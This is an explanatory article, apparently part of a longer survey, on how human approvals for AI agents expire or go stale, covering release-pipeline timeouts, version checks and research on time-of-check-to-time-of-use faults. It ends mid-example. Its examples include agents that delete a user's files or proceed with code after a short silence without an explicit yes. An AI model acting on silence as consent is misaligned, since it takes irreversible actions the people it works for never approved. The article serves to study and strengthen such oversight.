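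A senior NATO official was calmer, telling RFE/RL that members had broken silence many times. The three objectors may also have won a narrower plan. The plans of 6 February included extra protection for NATO's European bases and the possible use of troops from the Balkans elsewhere. After the objections, Robertson made a proposal specifically for Turkey's defence, and the committee's decision covered only surveillance aircraft and defences against missiles and chemical or biological weapons.

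Apache deliberately makes objecting take a little more effort by expecting objectors to suggest an alternative, which discourages people from objecting for the sake of it. This is a better deterrent than political pressure because its effect depends on the strength of the objection, while political pressure is hardest on members with few allies, however good their reasons.

Even willing members may stay silent because their doubts are too small to justify stopping everyone else. In Apache's voting system, a developer can express such doubts by voting −0, which means roughly "I'd rather we didn't, but I won't stand in the way". A vote of +0.9 means that they like the idea but can't help with it. Under lazy consensus, developers with either view might stay silent, and the proposer could not tell them apart.

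States could put their doubts on record without blocking a text by staying silent and sending the UN a written explanation of their position, which it would circulate or post online. Co-sponsors could not do this because they had already endorsed the text. The Assembly also began negotiating a way to vote remotely, and its staff suggested at least 24 hours' notice so that states could get instructions from their governments. Despite the criticisms of the silence procedure, Nesi points out that it let the Assembly adopt resolutions on COVID-19 at a time when the Security Council had not managed to.

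### Testing the folder and the 60-second timer

The table shows whether two agents meet these conditions. One is the agent from the folder example, which deletes the files after an hour of silence on a Friday evening. The other is a coding agent that proceeds after 60 seconds.

| Condition | Folder with a one-hour timer | Coding agent with a 60-second timer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the rule | The user does if they turned the timer on; the colleague who uses the folder does not | Only if the user turned the timer on or read about it |
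| The notice reaches people expected to read it | No: the user has left, and nobody tells the colleague | Often not: the user may be in another window |
| The period suits their working week | No: the hour falls after work on a Friday | No: a short phone call outlasts it |
| Objecting is cheap | Yes: the user only has to say no | Yes, for a user who has had time to think |
| One objection stops the matter | Until 18:00, when the agent deletes the files | Until the timer runs out; after that, only if the agent can undo its work |

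Both agents do best on ease of objecting, because nobody treats a user as defiant for telling a program not to delete something. But a user who never sees the question can't object, so *d* remains close to zero.

The agent could have handled the folder as an Apache developer would. On Friday at 17:00, it could have emailed everyone who used the folder, then waited until Monday at 17:00. The user would have had all of Monday's working day to reply, and the colleague could have objected before or after adding 40 files on Saturday. A longer wait usually gives the facts more time to change, but here the colleague who changed them would have received the notice.

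Three days is a reasonable wait for a folder that nobody has used in 90 days. It is far too long for a coding agent that needs to choose a function's name, at 4,320 times the length of the 60-second timer.

Commit-then-review is a better model for small choices like that, because the user can undo them later. Deleting files with no backup is more like an Apache release, so the agent should wait for an explicit yes.

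## Approvals that expire in release pipelines and agent platforms

A team that requires explicit approval has to decide how long to wait for it and how long it stays valid. Software teams have long faced both questions in release pipelines, the automated steps that build a program, test it and deliver it to customers. Many pipelines pause before the final step until a person approves.

The time a pipeline waits for an answer is separate from the time between an approval and the pipeline acting on it. If a pipeline asks on Monday, a manager approves on Wednesday and the release goes out on Friday, each period lasts two days, and the facts behind the release are four days old. A company that limits only the first period, to three days, would allow this release, and would still allow it if the pipeline acted a month after the manager's approval.

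### How long GitHub and AWS wait for an answer

According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can list up to six people or groups who may approve a deployment, and one approval is enough. The deployment can wait up to 30 days for that approval. GitHub normally cancels a job that reaches such a limit, although an earlier version of GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* described the job as failing. Either way, the team has to restart the job if it still wants the release.

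GitHub also cancels any run after 35 days, including the time it spends waiting. If the first approver in a pipeline with two approvals takes the full 30 days, only five days remain for the second approver and the rest of the work.

In April 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a similar limit for jobs triggered by Copilot, its coding agent. In the preview, these jobs do not start until a person with write access approves them, and GitHub deletes any that are still unapproved after 30 days.

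CodePipeline, a release service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, waits seven days by default for someone to answer an approval request. If nobody does, the approval step fails and the release stops, according to AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage*. An answer in *CodePipeline Approval Stage Timeout Configuration* says the limit is fixed, but by February 2025 developers could set a different one for each approval, as go-to-k (2025) noted when adding the option to an AWS programming toolkit. A separate AWS service that automates maintenance also waits seven days by default and allows at most 30.

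Both companies treat silence as a refusal, which is the safe choice for a release. But CodePipeline shows the same status, "Failed", whether the approver rejects the release or doesn't answer for a week. An agent that read only this status could not tell which had happened, much as Cursor's agent could not tell a skipped question from an unanswered one.

Giving approvers a long time to answer is risky even when the action can't change. A GitHub job waiting for approval will deploy the code as it was when the job started. If the team releases a newer version in the meantime, approving the old job on day 20 will replace the newer version with the older one. In *GitHub Actions Workflows*, a discussion among GitHub users, one person asked for a way to set a shorter time limit, as Microsoft's Azure DevOps allows.

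### How long a yes can go unused

CodePipeline resumes as soon as somebody approves, so an approval has almost no time to go stale. In version 16 of GitLab, another software development platform, a person must still start the job by hand after the approval, according to GitLab's *Deployment approvals*. If that person is busy, the approval can go stale before the job starts.

According to the current version of GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, an approved job doesn't start until it has met any other conditions the team has set. One such condition is a wait timer, which can delay a job by up to 30 days. If the timer is set to ten days and a reviewer approves on the first day, the approval is about nine days old when the job starts. GitHub publishes no time limit on the approval itself, only a 35-day limit on the whole run. A team can reduce the time between approval and start without new software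 by asking reviewers to hold their answer until the timer has nearly run out.

### Approvals that lapse when the work changes

An approval's age is only a rough guide to whether it still applies. A month-old approval can be sound if nothing has changed, but one given an hour ago is stale if somebody has rewritten the code since. Some tools therefore cancel an approval when the thing it covers changes.

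After a reviewer approves a pull request on GitHub, its author can still add commits (saved sets of changes) before anyone merges it, so the merged code may include lines the reviewer never saw. If the team has turned on the option to dismiss stale approvals, GitHub records how the proposed code differed from the main branch at the time of the approval. When that difference changes, GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge until somebody approves again. The option is particularly useful with a coding agent, which can add several commits while its reviewer is away.

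The rule misses changes elsewhere in the project. Suppose an approved pull request adds a call to the function `send_invoice`, and a colleague then renames that function in the main branch. The pull request's own lines haven't changed, so the approval stands, but the merged program doesn't work.

HashiCorp's Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers and databases, applies a similar rule. A team describes in text files the setup it wants, and Terraform compares this with the state, its record of what already exists. Terraform then lists the changes it would make, which the team can save as a plan for somebody to approve. The state has a serial number that rises whenever Terraform saves a change to it. If the number has risen since Terraform made the plan, Terraform rejects the plan as stale.

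This catches only changes that Terraform has recorded. If an engineer resizes a server by hand on the cloud provider's website, the serial number stays the same and Terraform accepts the old plan.

### Version 7 and version 8

Programmers call Terraform's method optimistic concurrency, and GitHub's comparison works similarly. A program records a version number when it reads something, and makes its change only if the number is still the same. The method is called optimistic because programmers assume two people will rarely change the same thing at once, so everyone can keep working. The alternative is a lock, which in the folder example would have kept the colleague out all weekend.

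The If-Match header is the web's standard way to do this. Suppose an agent manages a shop's price list, stored as a single file on a web server.

1. The agent reads the list. The server sends it with a label, called an ETag, that identifies it as version 7.
2. The agent asks the shop's manager whether it may raise the delivery fee from $5 to $6, and stores the label with the question.
3. While the manager is thinking, a colleague corrects the price of a lamp and saves version 8.
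4. The manager approves the new fee.
5. The agent sends the server a new list, based on version 7, with the header `If-Match: "7"`.
6. The server finds that the current version is 8, leaves the file alone and replies with error 412, "Precondition Failed".

Without the header, the server would have accepted the agent's list and restored the lamp's wrong price. Instead, the agent has to read version 8 and ask the manager again. The server also compares the versions and saves the file in one step, so nobody can make a change in between. If the agent checked the version itself and then sent the list, there would be a short gap in which someone could change the file.

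The agent must send the label it received in step 1. If it reads the list again just before saving, it will receive the label for version 8, send `If-Match: "8"` and succeed, even though the manager's answer was about version 7. This may be harmless if the colleague only corrected the price of a lamp. But if the colleague had made delivery free for the summer, the agent would restore a charge that the manager might well have refused.

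A version number can be used to detect changes only to the item it belongs to. In the earlier invoice example, somebody blocked the vendor while the invoice stayed the same, so the agent would also have needed the version number of the vendor's record. Narrative, whose platform runs agents that can pause for an answer, uses optimistic concurrency for the agents' conversations. This could presumably stop two people from giving different answers to the same question, but it would not detect a change to the files the question was about.

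### When harmless changes cancel good approvals

A strict check cancels many approvals that are still good. Terraform's serial number covers everything in one state, so a colleague who adds a database can void a plan that concerns only a web server. With GitHub's option turned on, an author who corrects a spelling mistake has to ask for approval again.

Slow answers make this much worse. Let *c* be the average number of changes per hour and *T* the number of hours the approver takes. If changes arrive at random, the chance that none arrives during the wait is

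*e*<sup>−*cT*</sup>.

The agent then has to ask *e*<sup>*cT*</sup> times on average to get an approval that is still valid when it arrives. For a file that changes once every eight hours, the agent asks about 1.3 times if the approver answers in two hours, but about 20 times if the approver takes a day.

Most of those repeat requests may be unnecessary. If only one change in ten matters to the decision, there is a 26% chance of an important change within a day, but the check cancels 95% of approvals in that time. Nearly three in four of the cancelled approvals would still have been valid.

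The check works better when the version number covers only the facts behind the decision. If it ignored the nine in ten changes that are harmless, the agent would ask the slow approver only 1.35 times on average. A team that uses Terraform can narrow what each version number covers by splitting its state into smaller ones, such as one for the network and one for the databases. But somebody has to decide in advance which facts matter, and if they forget one, such as whether the vendor is still in good standing, a change to it won't cancel the approval.

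Repeated requests also cause approval fatigue. GitHub can show reviewers only what has changed since their last review, which makes each new approval quicker. A team that loses patience can instead turn off the dismissal rule, but then later changes can go through on the old approval, whether they correct a spelling mistake or introduce a security hole.

By default, GitHub also lets administrators override deployment rules and start every waiting job at once. Azure Pipelines keeps approval settings outside the file that defines the pipeline, so a developer can't avoid the wait by editing that file to remove the check.

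A time limit is still useful for changes that no version number records, such as a manager's second thoughts about the budget, but it has to be short. If something important changes every 80 hours on average, an approval must expire after about four hours to keep the chance of staleness at 5%. At that rate, the chance that nothing important changes in 30 days is about 1 in 8,000, so GitHub's 30-day limit is good for clearing away abandoned jobs but does little to prevent stale approvals in a busy project.

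### Refusing a trade after 25 seconds

Agent developers now have to choose these limits too. During a live coding session in September, an audience member asked what happens if an agent requests approval and the user does not answer. El Bruno (2026) replied in *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* with a sample program built on Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for writing agents. A user tells the agent to buy ten Microsoft shares in a simulated trade, which requires approval. The user has five seconds to type yes or no. If they type nothing, or something else, the program asks again, and after five attempts it refuses the trade.

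The user therefore has 25 seconds at most. El Bruno's principle is that "Silence is not consent," and the program also refuses the trade if the user cancels or if it can't read the keyboard. A refusal applies to the rest of the user's request, so the model can't keep asking until the user gives in.

The program records one reason when the user typed no and a different one when the attempts ran out, so its refusals are more informative than Cursor's were. However, it doesn't distinguish silence from invalid answers, so a user who typed "sure" five times would get the same refusal as one who never answered.

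El Bruno chose such short times for a live demonstration and advises developers to set limits that suit their users and the risk. The order gives the number of shares but no price, which hardly matters within 25 seconds. If the request stayed open overnight, the user could approve it the next morning and buy at a price they had never seen.

The Agent Framework does not supply a timer, so the one in the sample is the sample's own. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* describes an agent that, when it needs approval, ends its run with a description of the input it needs. The developer's application has to get the answer and pass it to the agent in a new run. If the developer writes no timer, the request can stay open for as long as the application keeps it.

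*Building AI Agents That Wait For Humans* (Sattiraju, 2026) presents another sample for Microsoft's software, with a 72-hour limit on approval requests. In the article's example, an agent analyses a fault in a live system at 2:00, and an engineer approves the repair at 9:00. A request that nobody answers ends with the status "expired", which distinguishes it from a refusal.

Like Temporal's example agent, the program uses no computing power while it waits. When the answer comes, the software runs the program again from the beginning but reuses the saved result of every completed step. This avoids paying for the same analysis twice, but it means the agent resumes at 9:00 with the facts from 2:00. If the agent had proposed moving customers to a backup server, and the backup failed at 6:00, rerunning the program would not reveal the failure. The developer would have to add a check after the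 approval to detect it.

Reusing saved results also doesn't guarantee that an approved action happens only once. Dresher (2026) warns in *Introducing Azure Durable Task for Pydantic AI agents* that a step can run again if a crash interrupts it before the software saves the result. Holloran recommends recording each tool call's identifier along with its effect, and refusing to run the same call again. In effect, the approval then expires when the agent uses it.

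### How long Azure keeps a paused agent

Time limits in Foundry Agent Service, Microsoft's cloud service for running agents, range from ten minutes to none. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that a hosted agent, which runs on Microsoft's computers, "can pause indefinitely" for a reply. But Microsoft warns developers that "Runs expire 10 minutes after creation."

The ten-minute limit applies when an agent asks the developer's application to carry out a function and waits for the result. If the application first asks a person for approval, it has to get the answer and finish the function before the run expires. The ten minutes start when the run does, so if the agent has already worked for six, the approver has less than four. Microsoft lists "expired" as a final state, so an approval that arrives after that can't resume the run. A hosted agent can avoid the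 problem by ending its turn with the question, because the person's reply then starts a new turn.

Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions* gives separate limits for the session, which is the private workspace where a hosted agent keeps its files. Microsoft keeps the conversation until someone deletes it.

| What Azure keeps | For how long | Effect on a pending approval |
|---|---|---|
| A run waiting for a function's result | 10 minutes from the start of the run | A later yes has no run to resume |
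| Computing power for a hosted session | 15 minutes without activity | None: Azure saves the files and restarts the session when the answer comes |
| The session's files | Up to 30 days | A later yes may reach an agent that has lost its working files |
| The conversation | Until somebody deletes it | The question and its history remain |

An agent whose request was approved on day 40 would therefore still have the question, but might have lost the spreadsheet it had prepared for the job. Microsoft's published limits for the service cap a conversation at 100,000 messages but include no deadline for approvals. Bertram explains that developers have to write the timeout themselves, along with a record of who approved the action and what that person saw.

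Microsoft's durable agents can run for days or weeks, and developers can choose to remove sessions that have been idle for a certain time. An agent waiting for a person is idle, so if the idle limit is shorter than the deadline for an answer, the cleanup could remove the session before the person replies.

A hosted session also stays on the version of the agent that started it, even if the developer publishes a newer one. The version that asked for approval is therefore the one that acts on it, as the approver would usually expect. But if the newer version was meant to fix a dangerous fault, the faulty version can still act on an approval that arrives weeks later.

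Taking away someone's power to approve can also be slow. Bertram warns that if an application accepts a shared key, anyone who finds the key can approve a refund, and tells developers to turn off shared-key access. Azure may keep accepting old keys for minutes or even hours afterwards because it checks them against a saved copy of the settings, so developers should try an old key and confirm that Azure rejects it. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, quotes a practitioner's proposal for a similar test of agents, which partly inspired a set of tests of Foundry. The tester withdraws an agent's access while a second agent working for it has an action in the queue, then checks that the action does not go ahead.

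## Two experiments on checks that go out of date

Companies' time limits on approvals range from ten minutes to 30 days. The limits seem to depend mostly on how long a company is willing to keep a job waiting, so they are a poor guide to how quickly the facts behind an approval change. Two research groups have come closer to measuring this. One counted how often an AI agent's plans rely on an earlier check, and the other replayed approvals after a delay to see how many were still right.

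Programmers had found TOCTOU errors in operating systems by 1974, when McPhee described seven kinds of error in IBM's older software. Carlstedt's 1978 bibliography, *Protection Errors in Operating Systems*, indexes that paper under "time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem". In a typical case, a program asked the operating system to copy data into part of the computer's memory. The system checked that the program was allowed to use that part, then queued the request until the disk was free. If the address in the request changed during the wait, the data went to a part of memory the system had not checked. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) later set out two conditions for exploiting such an error: there must be a gap between the check and the use, and the attacker must be able to change the checked item during that gap.

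### Sixty-six tasks for an office agent

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of the fault in agents built on language models. Its test set, TOCTOU-Bench, is drawn from 97 tasks in AgentDojo, an existing collection in which an agent works with a simulated bank, travel service, office suite or Slack workspace. Lilienthal and Hong removed tasks designed to test prompt injection, and tasks that need only one tool call, because checking something and then acting on it takes at least two. This left 66 tasks.

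They then went through the correct sequence of tool calls for each task by hand. They labelled a task vulnerable if an early call read something, such as an inbox or a calendar, and a later call relied on it staying the same. By this definition, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. In one task, the agent must find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply that the mug is in the meeting room. The agent has to read the channels before it can reply, and Alice might find the mug in the meantime.

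The 56 tasks contain a gap in which something could change, which is only half of what Bishop and Dilger require. Most office work involves reading something and then acting on it, so the high figure isn't surprising. It doesn't mean that agents make a mistake in 56 of the 66 tasks.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three remedies on an agent running GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In one, prompt rewriting, a model rewords the user's request before the agent makes a plan, so that the request doesn't call for a separate check. For example, a request to see whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment.

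State monitoring happens while the agent works. GPT-4o had already read the descriptions of the agent's tools and marked every pair of calls that could form a risky check and use. When the agent is about to complete a marked pair, the software halts the call and alerts the user.

Tool fusing replaces a marked pair with a single tool that makes both calls at once, so the agent's model no longer spends time reasoning between them.

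| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State monitoring | Caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's own solutions, and 14% of those the agent planned |
| Tool fusing, tested in Slack tasks | The average gap between the two calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |
| All three together | Runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds |

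Rewriting helped with only two tasks, although it made no safe plan vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong think the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of method, and that rewriting might help more with open-ended ones. The monitor did badly because it used only the tools' descriptions, whereas the people labelling the tasks also considered the user's request and the agent's plan. On the agent's own plans, it scored 0.57 for telling vulnerable sequences from safe ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

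The combined result is hard to interpret. By hand labelling, 55 of the agent's 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable, yet the combined test starts from 12%, and *Mind the Gap* does not explain the difference. The 12% may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 plans is about eight, and eight out of 66 is 12%. In that case, the remedies reduced flagged runs from about eight to about five, and most of the vulnerable plans went undetected before and after. A difference of three runs could also easily be due to chance.

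The gap shrinks much more, but this may protect the user less than it appears to. In a log of the coffee mug task, the agent had already read the channels and written its reply when the software swapped in a fused tool, which gets the list of channels and then immediately sends a message. The two calls are now close together, but the reply still depends on messages the agent read earlier, and the log contains no comparison between the old facts and the new ones. Fetching a fresh version number for the price list just before saving it would be a similar mistake.

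Fusing the check with the action also can't remove the gap when a person has to approve the action, because the person needs to see the facts before answering. At most, a system could fuse a second check with the action after the person answers.

### Browser agents and newer tests

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, counts only two papers on the fault: *Mind the Gap* and *Atomicity for Agents*, a study of agents that use a web browser. In the browser study, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built web pages and five real websites. These agents take several seconds to choose each click, and the page can change in that time.

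All ten agents acted on outdated pages in at least some of the tests. Three handled layout changes because they identified a button by its place in the page's code rather than its position on the screen. But these three failed like the others when the button stayed the same and the facts around it changed. In one test, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent sees it but before the agent clicks.

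Jiang and colleagues found that warning the agent about page changes in its instructions made no measurable difference, which fits the weak result for prompt rewriting. A check just before each action worked much better. Their software recorded relevant changes from the moment the agent looked at the page and cancelled the action if it found any. They tested one agent on 14 cases, ten times each, and counted a case as a failure if the agent went wrong even once. The agent failed all 14 cases without the check and none with it. About 0.13 seconds passed between the check and the click.

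That result means the agent never took the wrong action, though it may not have finished every task. When the page changes, the software stops the agent and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change, such as a new advertisement, can also trigger the alert. If the user is away, the alert also has to wait for an answer. On a page that changes often, an overnight wait would cancel nearly every approval, as it would with a strict version check.

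GPT-4o is an old model, but tests published in 2026 suggest that newer agents still have the problem. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, describes an agent that had to process a purchase order while new chat messages changed the budget and the vendor rules. The agent disregarded the messages. In *STT-Arena* (2026), a common reason for failure was that models kept following their original plan after conditions changed, for example by repeatedly trying a blocked route. *EnvOS* (2026) includes changes that nobody announces to the agent. This is closer to what happens while a request waits for approval, since a colleague who adds files to a folder has no reason to tell the agent.

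### Replaying an approval several steps later

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measures something closer to a stale approval. It studies self-adaptive systems, which monitor themselves and adjust their settings as conditions change. In the systems it considers, a language model approves or rejects each adjustment before it takes effect, and conditions keep changing while the model decides.

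The researchers used five simulators: a network of wireless sensors, a cloud computing service, an online marketplace that repairs its own faults, an image recognition system that switches between models, and a scheduler that sends jobs to different computers. Each simulator runs in steps, and the researchers recorded the conditions at every step.

The experiment worked as follows:

1. At some step in the recording, the simulator's controller proposed an action.
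2. A fixed rule judged whether the action was acceptable under the conditions at that step. In the sensor network, the rule depended on whether the network was losing more than 10% of its data packets.
3. The researchers kept the action the same and moved between one and ten steps ahead in the recording.
4. They applied the same rule again, under the later conditions.

A verdict counted as changed if the two answers differed. At a delay of eight steps, 5.3% of verdicts had changed in the job scheduler and 48.4% in the sensor network, with the other simulators in between.

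These figures overstate the number of stale approvals because they also count refusals that would now be approvals. An outdated refusal is a missed opportunity, but it doesn't lead the system to do something it shouldn't. Shraga and colleagues therefore also measured how many correct approvals had become wrong by the time the system used them. After eight steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% had become wrong. The steps are counted from when the system reads the conditions, not from the approval.

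### The simplest model of ageing

The five simulators provide a test of the simplest way to estimate how fast an approval goes out of date. Like the earlier estimate for version checks, it assumes that changes arrive at random, equally often in any hour, and that any change puts the approval out of date. If an approval depends on *n* independent facts, and each changes on average once every *τ* hours, the chance that at least one has changed after *t* hours is

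1 − *e*<sup>−*nt*/*τ*</sup>.

The table gives the results for facts that change on average once in ten days, or 240 hours.

| Time between reading the facts and acting | One fact | Five independent facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 hours | 1% | 5% |
| 15 hours, such as from 18:00 to 09:00 | 6% | 27% |
| 64 hours, as in the folder example | 23% | 74% |

To keep the chance below 1%, the agent would have to use an approval based on one fact within about 2.4 hours. With five facts, it would have only 29 minutes. An overnight approval that depends on enough facts can therefore be unreliable even if each fact seems stable.

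The model is useful for a rough estimate, but its predictions are far too high in the simulators. In the sensor network and the cloud service, about 48% of verdicts had changed after one step. If every later step had carried the same risk, 99.5% would have changed after eight, but the figure was still about 48%. In the marketplace, 16.5% had changed after one step and 32.7% after eight, less than half the 76% the model would predict.

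One likely reason is that facts can change back. Packet loss may rise above the limit and fall below it a moment later, making the approval right again. If a fact switches between two values at random, equally often in each direction, the chance that it differs from its starting value never exceeds 50%. The sensor network and the cloud service seem to behave much like this, although Shraga and colleagues point out that the results alone don't establish the cause.

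In office work, the model can also be wrong in the other direction, because changes are not spread evenly over the day. Suppose the fact still changes once in ten days on average, but only during working hours, eight hours a day from Monday to Friday. It then changes about once every 57 working hours. An approval that waits overnight, from 18:00 to 09:00, is as good in the morning as it was the evening before. One that waits eight hours during the working day is riskier, although the wait is shorter. It has a 13% chance of being out of date, about four times what the model predicts.

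The figure for five facts is correct only if they change independently. If a reorganisation changes a project's budget, manager and list of suppliers on the same day, those facts go out of date together. If all five facts always changed together, the chance that any were out of date after 15 hours would be 6%, not 27%.

Other facts change at a known time rather than becoming gradually less likely to hold. If a sale ends at midnight, an approval to buy at the sale price is good at 23:59 and useless two minutes later.

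An approval can also become wrong because of what the agent has done since. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission may remain in force after its task is complete, and that a call valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. A user who lets an agent send a customer a reminder has probably not agreed to a fiftieth, even if the agent sends all fifty within an hour.

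### Why one expiry time cannot suit every task

After eight steps, nearly half the verdicts had changed in the sensor network, compared with about one in 19 in the job scheduler, where an eight-step expiry might be acceptable. Shortening the limit to one step would hardly help the sensor network, because about as many verdicts had already changed by then. For the scheduler, a one-step limit would mostly throw away good approvals.

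Some of the ninefold difference may come from the simulators' steps, which don't all represent the same amount of time. But a company that runs agents also has to deal with different timescales, since one approval may concern a share price and another an archive that nobody has opened for years. A single limit short enough for the share price would make the agent ask about the archive repeatedly.

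Whether an approval is still valid therefore depends on how quickly the relevant facts change and how much they would have to change to alter the answer, as well as on the approval's age.

### An expiry time for each approval

Shraga and colleagues built a method around these two quantities, which they call the Freshness-Bounded Shield. It gives each approval its own lifetime, based on how far a measurement is from its limit and how quickly it has been moving. If *m* is the distance from the limit and *v* is the average size of recent changes per step, the lifetime in steps is roughly

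*m* / *v*,

up to a fixed maximum. The average gives the latest change a weight of 10%, so one unusual step doesn't affect it much.

Suppose the sensor network may lose up to 10% of its packets and is currently losing 6%, four percentage points below the limit. If the loss has been moving by 0.4 points per step, the approval lasts ten steps, so the system can still use it after eight. If the loss has been moving by 0.8 points per step, the approval lasts only five. If the loss is moving slowly but is already at 9%, the approval lasts two steps. When an approval is older than its estimated lifetime, the system falls back on a different action chosen in advance.

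The researchers compared the full method with versions that used only the distance or only the speed. The table shows the share of correct approvals that had expired by the time the system used them, eight steps later.

| Simulator | No freshness test | Speed only | Distance only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 24.0% | 23.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloud service | 24.7% | 24.0% | 0% | 0% |
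| Online marketplace | 13.8% | 8.9% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Image recognition | 6.8% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Job scheduler | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.6% |

The distance-only version has the best figures, but a system can reach 0% by rejecting almost everything. So Shraga and colleagues also measured how well the sensor network performed, using a reward score on which less negative numbers are better. The network scored −960 with no freshness test, −1,050 with the distance-only version, and −960 with the full method. In this simulator, the full method therefore removed the expired approvals without lowering the network's overall score.

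It also brought no overall gain. The expired approvals may have done little harm in this simulator, or rejecting some good approvals may have cancelled out the benefit of stopping the expired ones.

A fixed deadline did worst, with a score of −1,200, but this was not quite a fair test of a single expiry time. Every approval in the test was eight steps old, so a fixed deadline could only accept them all or reject them all, and it presumably rejected them. A well-chosen deadline might do better where some approvals are fresh and others are old.

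### What the freshness test leaves out

The method needs a measurement with a limit, which many approvals don't have. In the folder example, the approval depended on whether anybody still needed the files, and there is no natural way to calculate how close that was to changing. The number of days since somebody last used the folder would not have helped, because it rose steadily until Saturday and then dropped to zero.

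Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden jump like this can make their method fail, because the method estimates future changes from recent ones. They call it a rule of thumb, not a guarantee of safety. The method also needs a safe alternative when an approval expires, and doing nothing is not always safe. They measured its effect on performance only in the sensor network at one delay, and did not test how much the results depended on the method's settings.

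A replayed recording also can't show how later conditions would have changed if the system had really waited eight steps before acting. The fixed rule covered only one aspect of each system, so an action that passed it might have been unsafe for another reason.

In the main experiment, the fixed rule rather than a language model gave the approvals, which let the researchers separate approvals that had gone out of date from those that were wrong to begin with. In a separate test on the sensor network, four language models approved or rejected the actions. Between 11.5% and 36.8% of their approvals were invalid eight steps later, but these figures include approvals that were mistaken from the start. Nobody has yet tested the freshness method on a language model's own approvals.

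### From seconds to a weekend

Neither study measured what happens when real users answer real agents hours later. The gap in Lilienthal and Hong's tests averaged 1.7 seconds, whereas the user in the folder example took 64 hours to reply. The longest delay in the simulators was ten steps. In Shraga and colleagues' example of a system that adjusts itself every quarter of a second, eight steps would take two seconds.

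Extrapolating these results to a night or a weekend would be little more than guesswork, because the risk in the simulators doesn't grow steadily with time. People also don't follow a fixed rule. A user may change their mind when nothing else has changed, or may already know about a colleague's new files and still want the folder deleted.

A company that runs background agents could measure much of this itself. It could save the facts that the agent gave with each question, look them up again when the agent is ready to act, and record how often they have changed. To learn how often the changes matter, it could show some users the new facts before the agent acts and ask whether they would still say yes.

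## Tying an approval to one action and checking again before acting

To handle a late answer from a user, software can recheck the facts before acting or keep some of them from changing while it waits. In 2026, researchers built systems that do one or the other.

### Two one-credit transfers and a ten-credit limit

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* presents MasuGate, a program that sits between agents and the databases they change. Its main example is a team that may spend 10 credits in any 24 hours and has already spent 9. One agent requests a transfer of one credit from Alice's account, and another requests the same from Bob's. Ordinary software checks each request against the 9 credits already spent and allows it because the total would be 10. Both transfers go through, bringing the team's spending to 11 credits.

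Each check was correct when it was made. The transfers conflict only through the team's budget. Applying optimistic concurrency to the two accounts would not have helped, because Bob's transfer never changed Alice's account.

When no person is involved, the gap between the check and the transfer may last a fraction of a second, so the two requests conflict only if they arrive almost together. But if Alice's transfer needs a manager's approval and the manager answers the next morning, any transfer the team makes overnight can use up the last credit.

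MasuGate aims for a result that could have occurred if the actions had happened one at a time, each judged just before it took effect. By that standard, one of the two transfers has to fail. The program handles a request as follows:

1. It works out which shared facts the rule depends on, here the team's spending and its limit.
2. It locks those facts, so other requests that depend on them have to wait. Requests from teams with separate budgets carry on.
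3. It applies the rule.
4. If the rule allows the transfer, MasuGate makes the transfer and updates the budget before releasing the lock.
5. If the rule requires a person's approval, MasuGate saves the request and can release the lock while the person decides.

Releasing the lock lets the rest of the team keep spending overnight but leaves the approval unprotected, so MasuGate needs another way to handle a slow answer.

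### Reserving the credit or checking again

MasuGate can reserve the credit when it asks the manager. The team then has nothing left to spend, and Bob's transfer fails at once. Alice's transfer uses the reserved credit if the manager approves it; otherwise, the credit goes back into the budget.

MasuGate can instead leave the credit available and apply the rule again when the answer arrives. Bob's transfer goes through overnight and brings the total to 10. The manager approves Alice's transfer in the morning, but MasuGate blocks it because the total would be 11.

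Both methods keep the team within its limit, but re-checking can waste the manager's time. In one test, a tenth of the transfers waited a second for approval while others competed for the same budgets. Re-checking lost every pending approval, and reserving lost none. The researchers set up the test so that competing transfers would use up the budgets during the wait, so the 100% loss is not a forecast for a real office.

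A reservation stops anyone else from using the money while the person decides. Suppose ten agents each reserve one credit on a Friday evening from an untouched budget of ten. The team then can't spend anything all weekend. If the manager refuses half the requests on Monday, five of those credits were held unnecessarily. A sensible compromise would be to let each reservation expire after a few hours and re-check any answer that comes later.

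Reservations also work only for things that somebody can set aside, such as money, stock or seats on a flight. The system has to check other conditions again before acting, such as whether a vendor is still in good standing or whether anyone is using a folder.

The researchers also compared reserving and re-checking in a simulation of 256 attempted purchases that shared budgets and stock. Each method completed 70.6 purchases on average, all of them valid. Omnigent, an existing tool for controlling agents, completed 107.6, but 41.4 of those relied on budgets or stock that other purchases had already used. Reserving and re-checking probably tied because the same budgets and stock limited both. If so, the choice between them affects who gets the last credit more than how many purchases go through.

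The simulation used scripts instead of language models, and each approval took one second. MasuGate's guarantee covers only changes that pass through it. If an administrator corrects a budget directly in the database, MasuGate can't coordinate that change with a pending transfer.

### An approval that works once

MasuGate can establish that a team can afford a payment, but the payment may still do something the manager did not approve. EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions*, gives the agent a right to one execution and then compares the result with what the person approved. Its example is invoice 4711, which an agent is to mark as paid:

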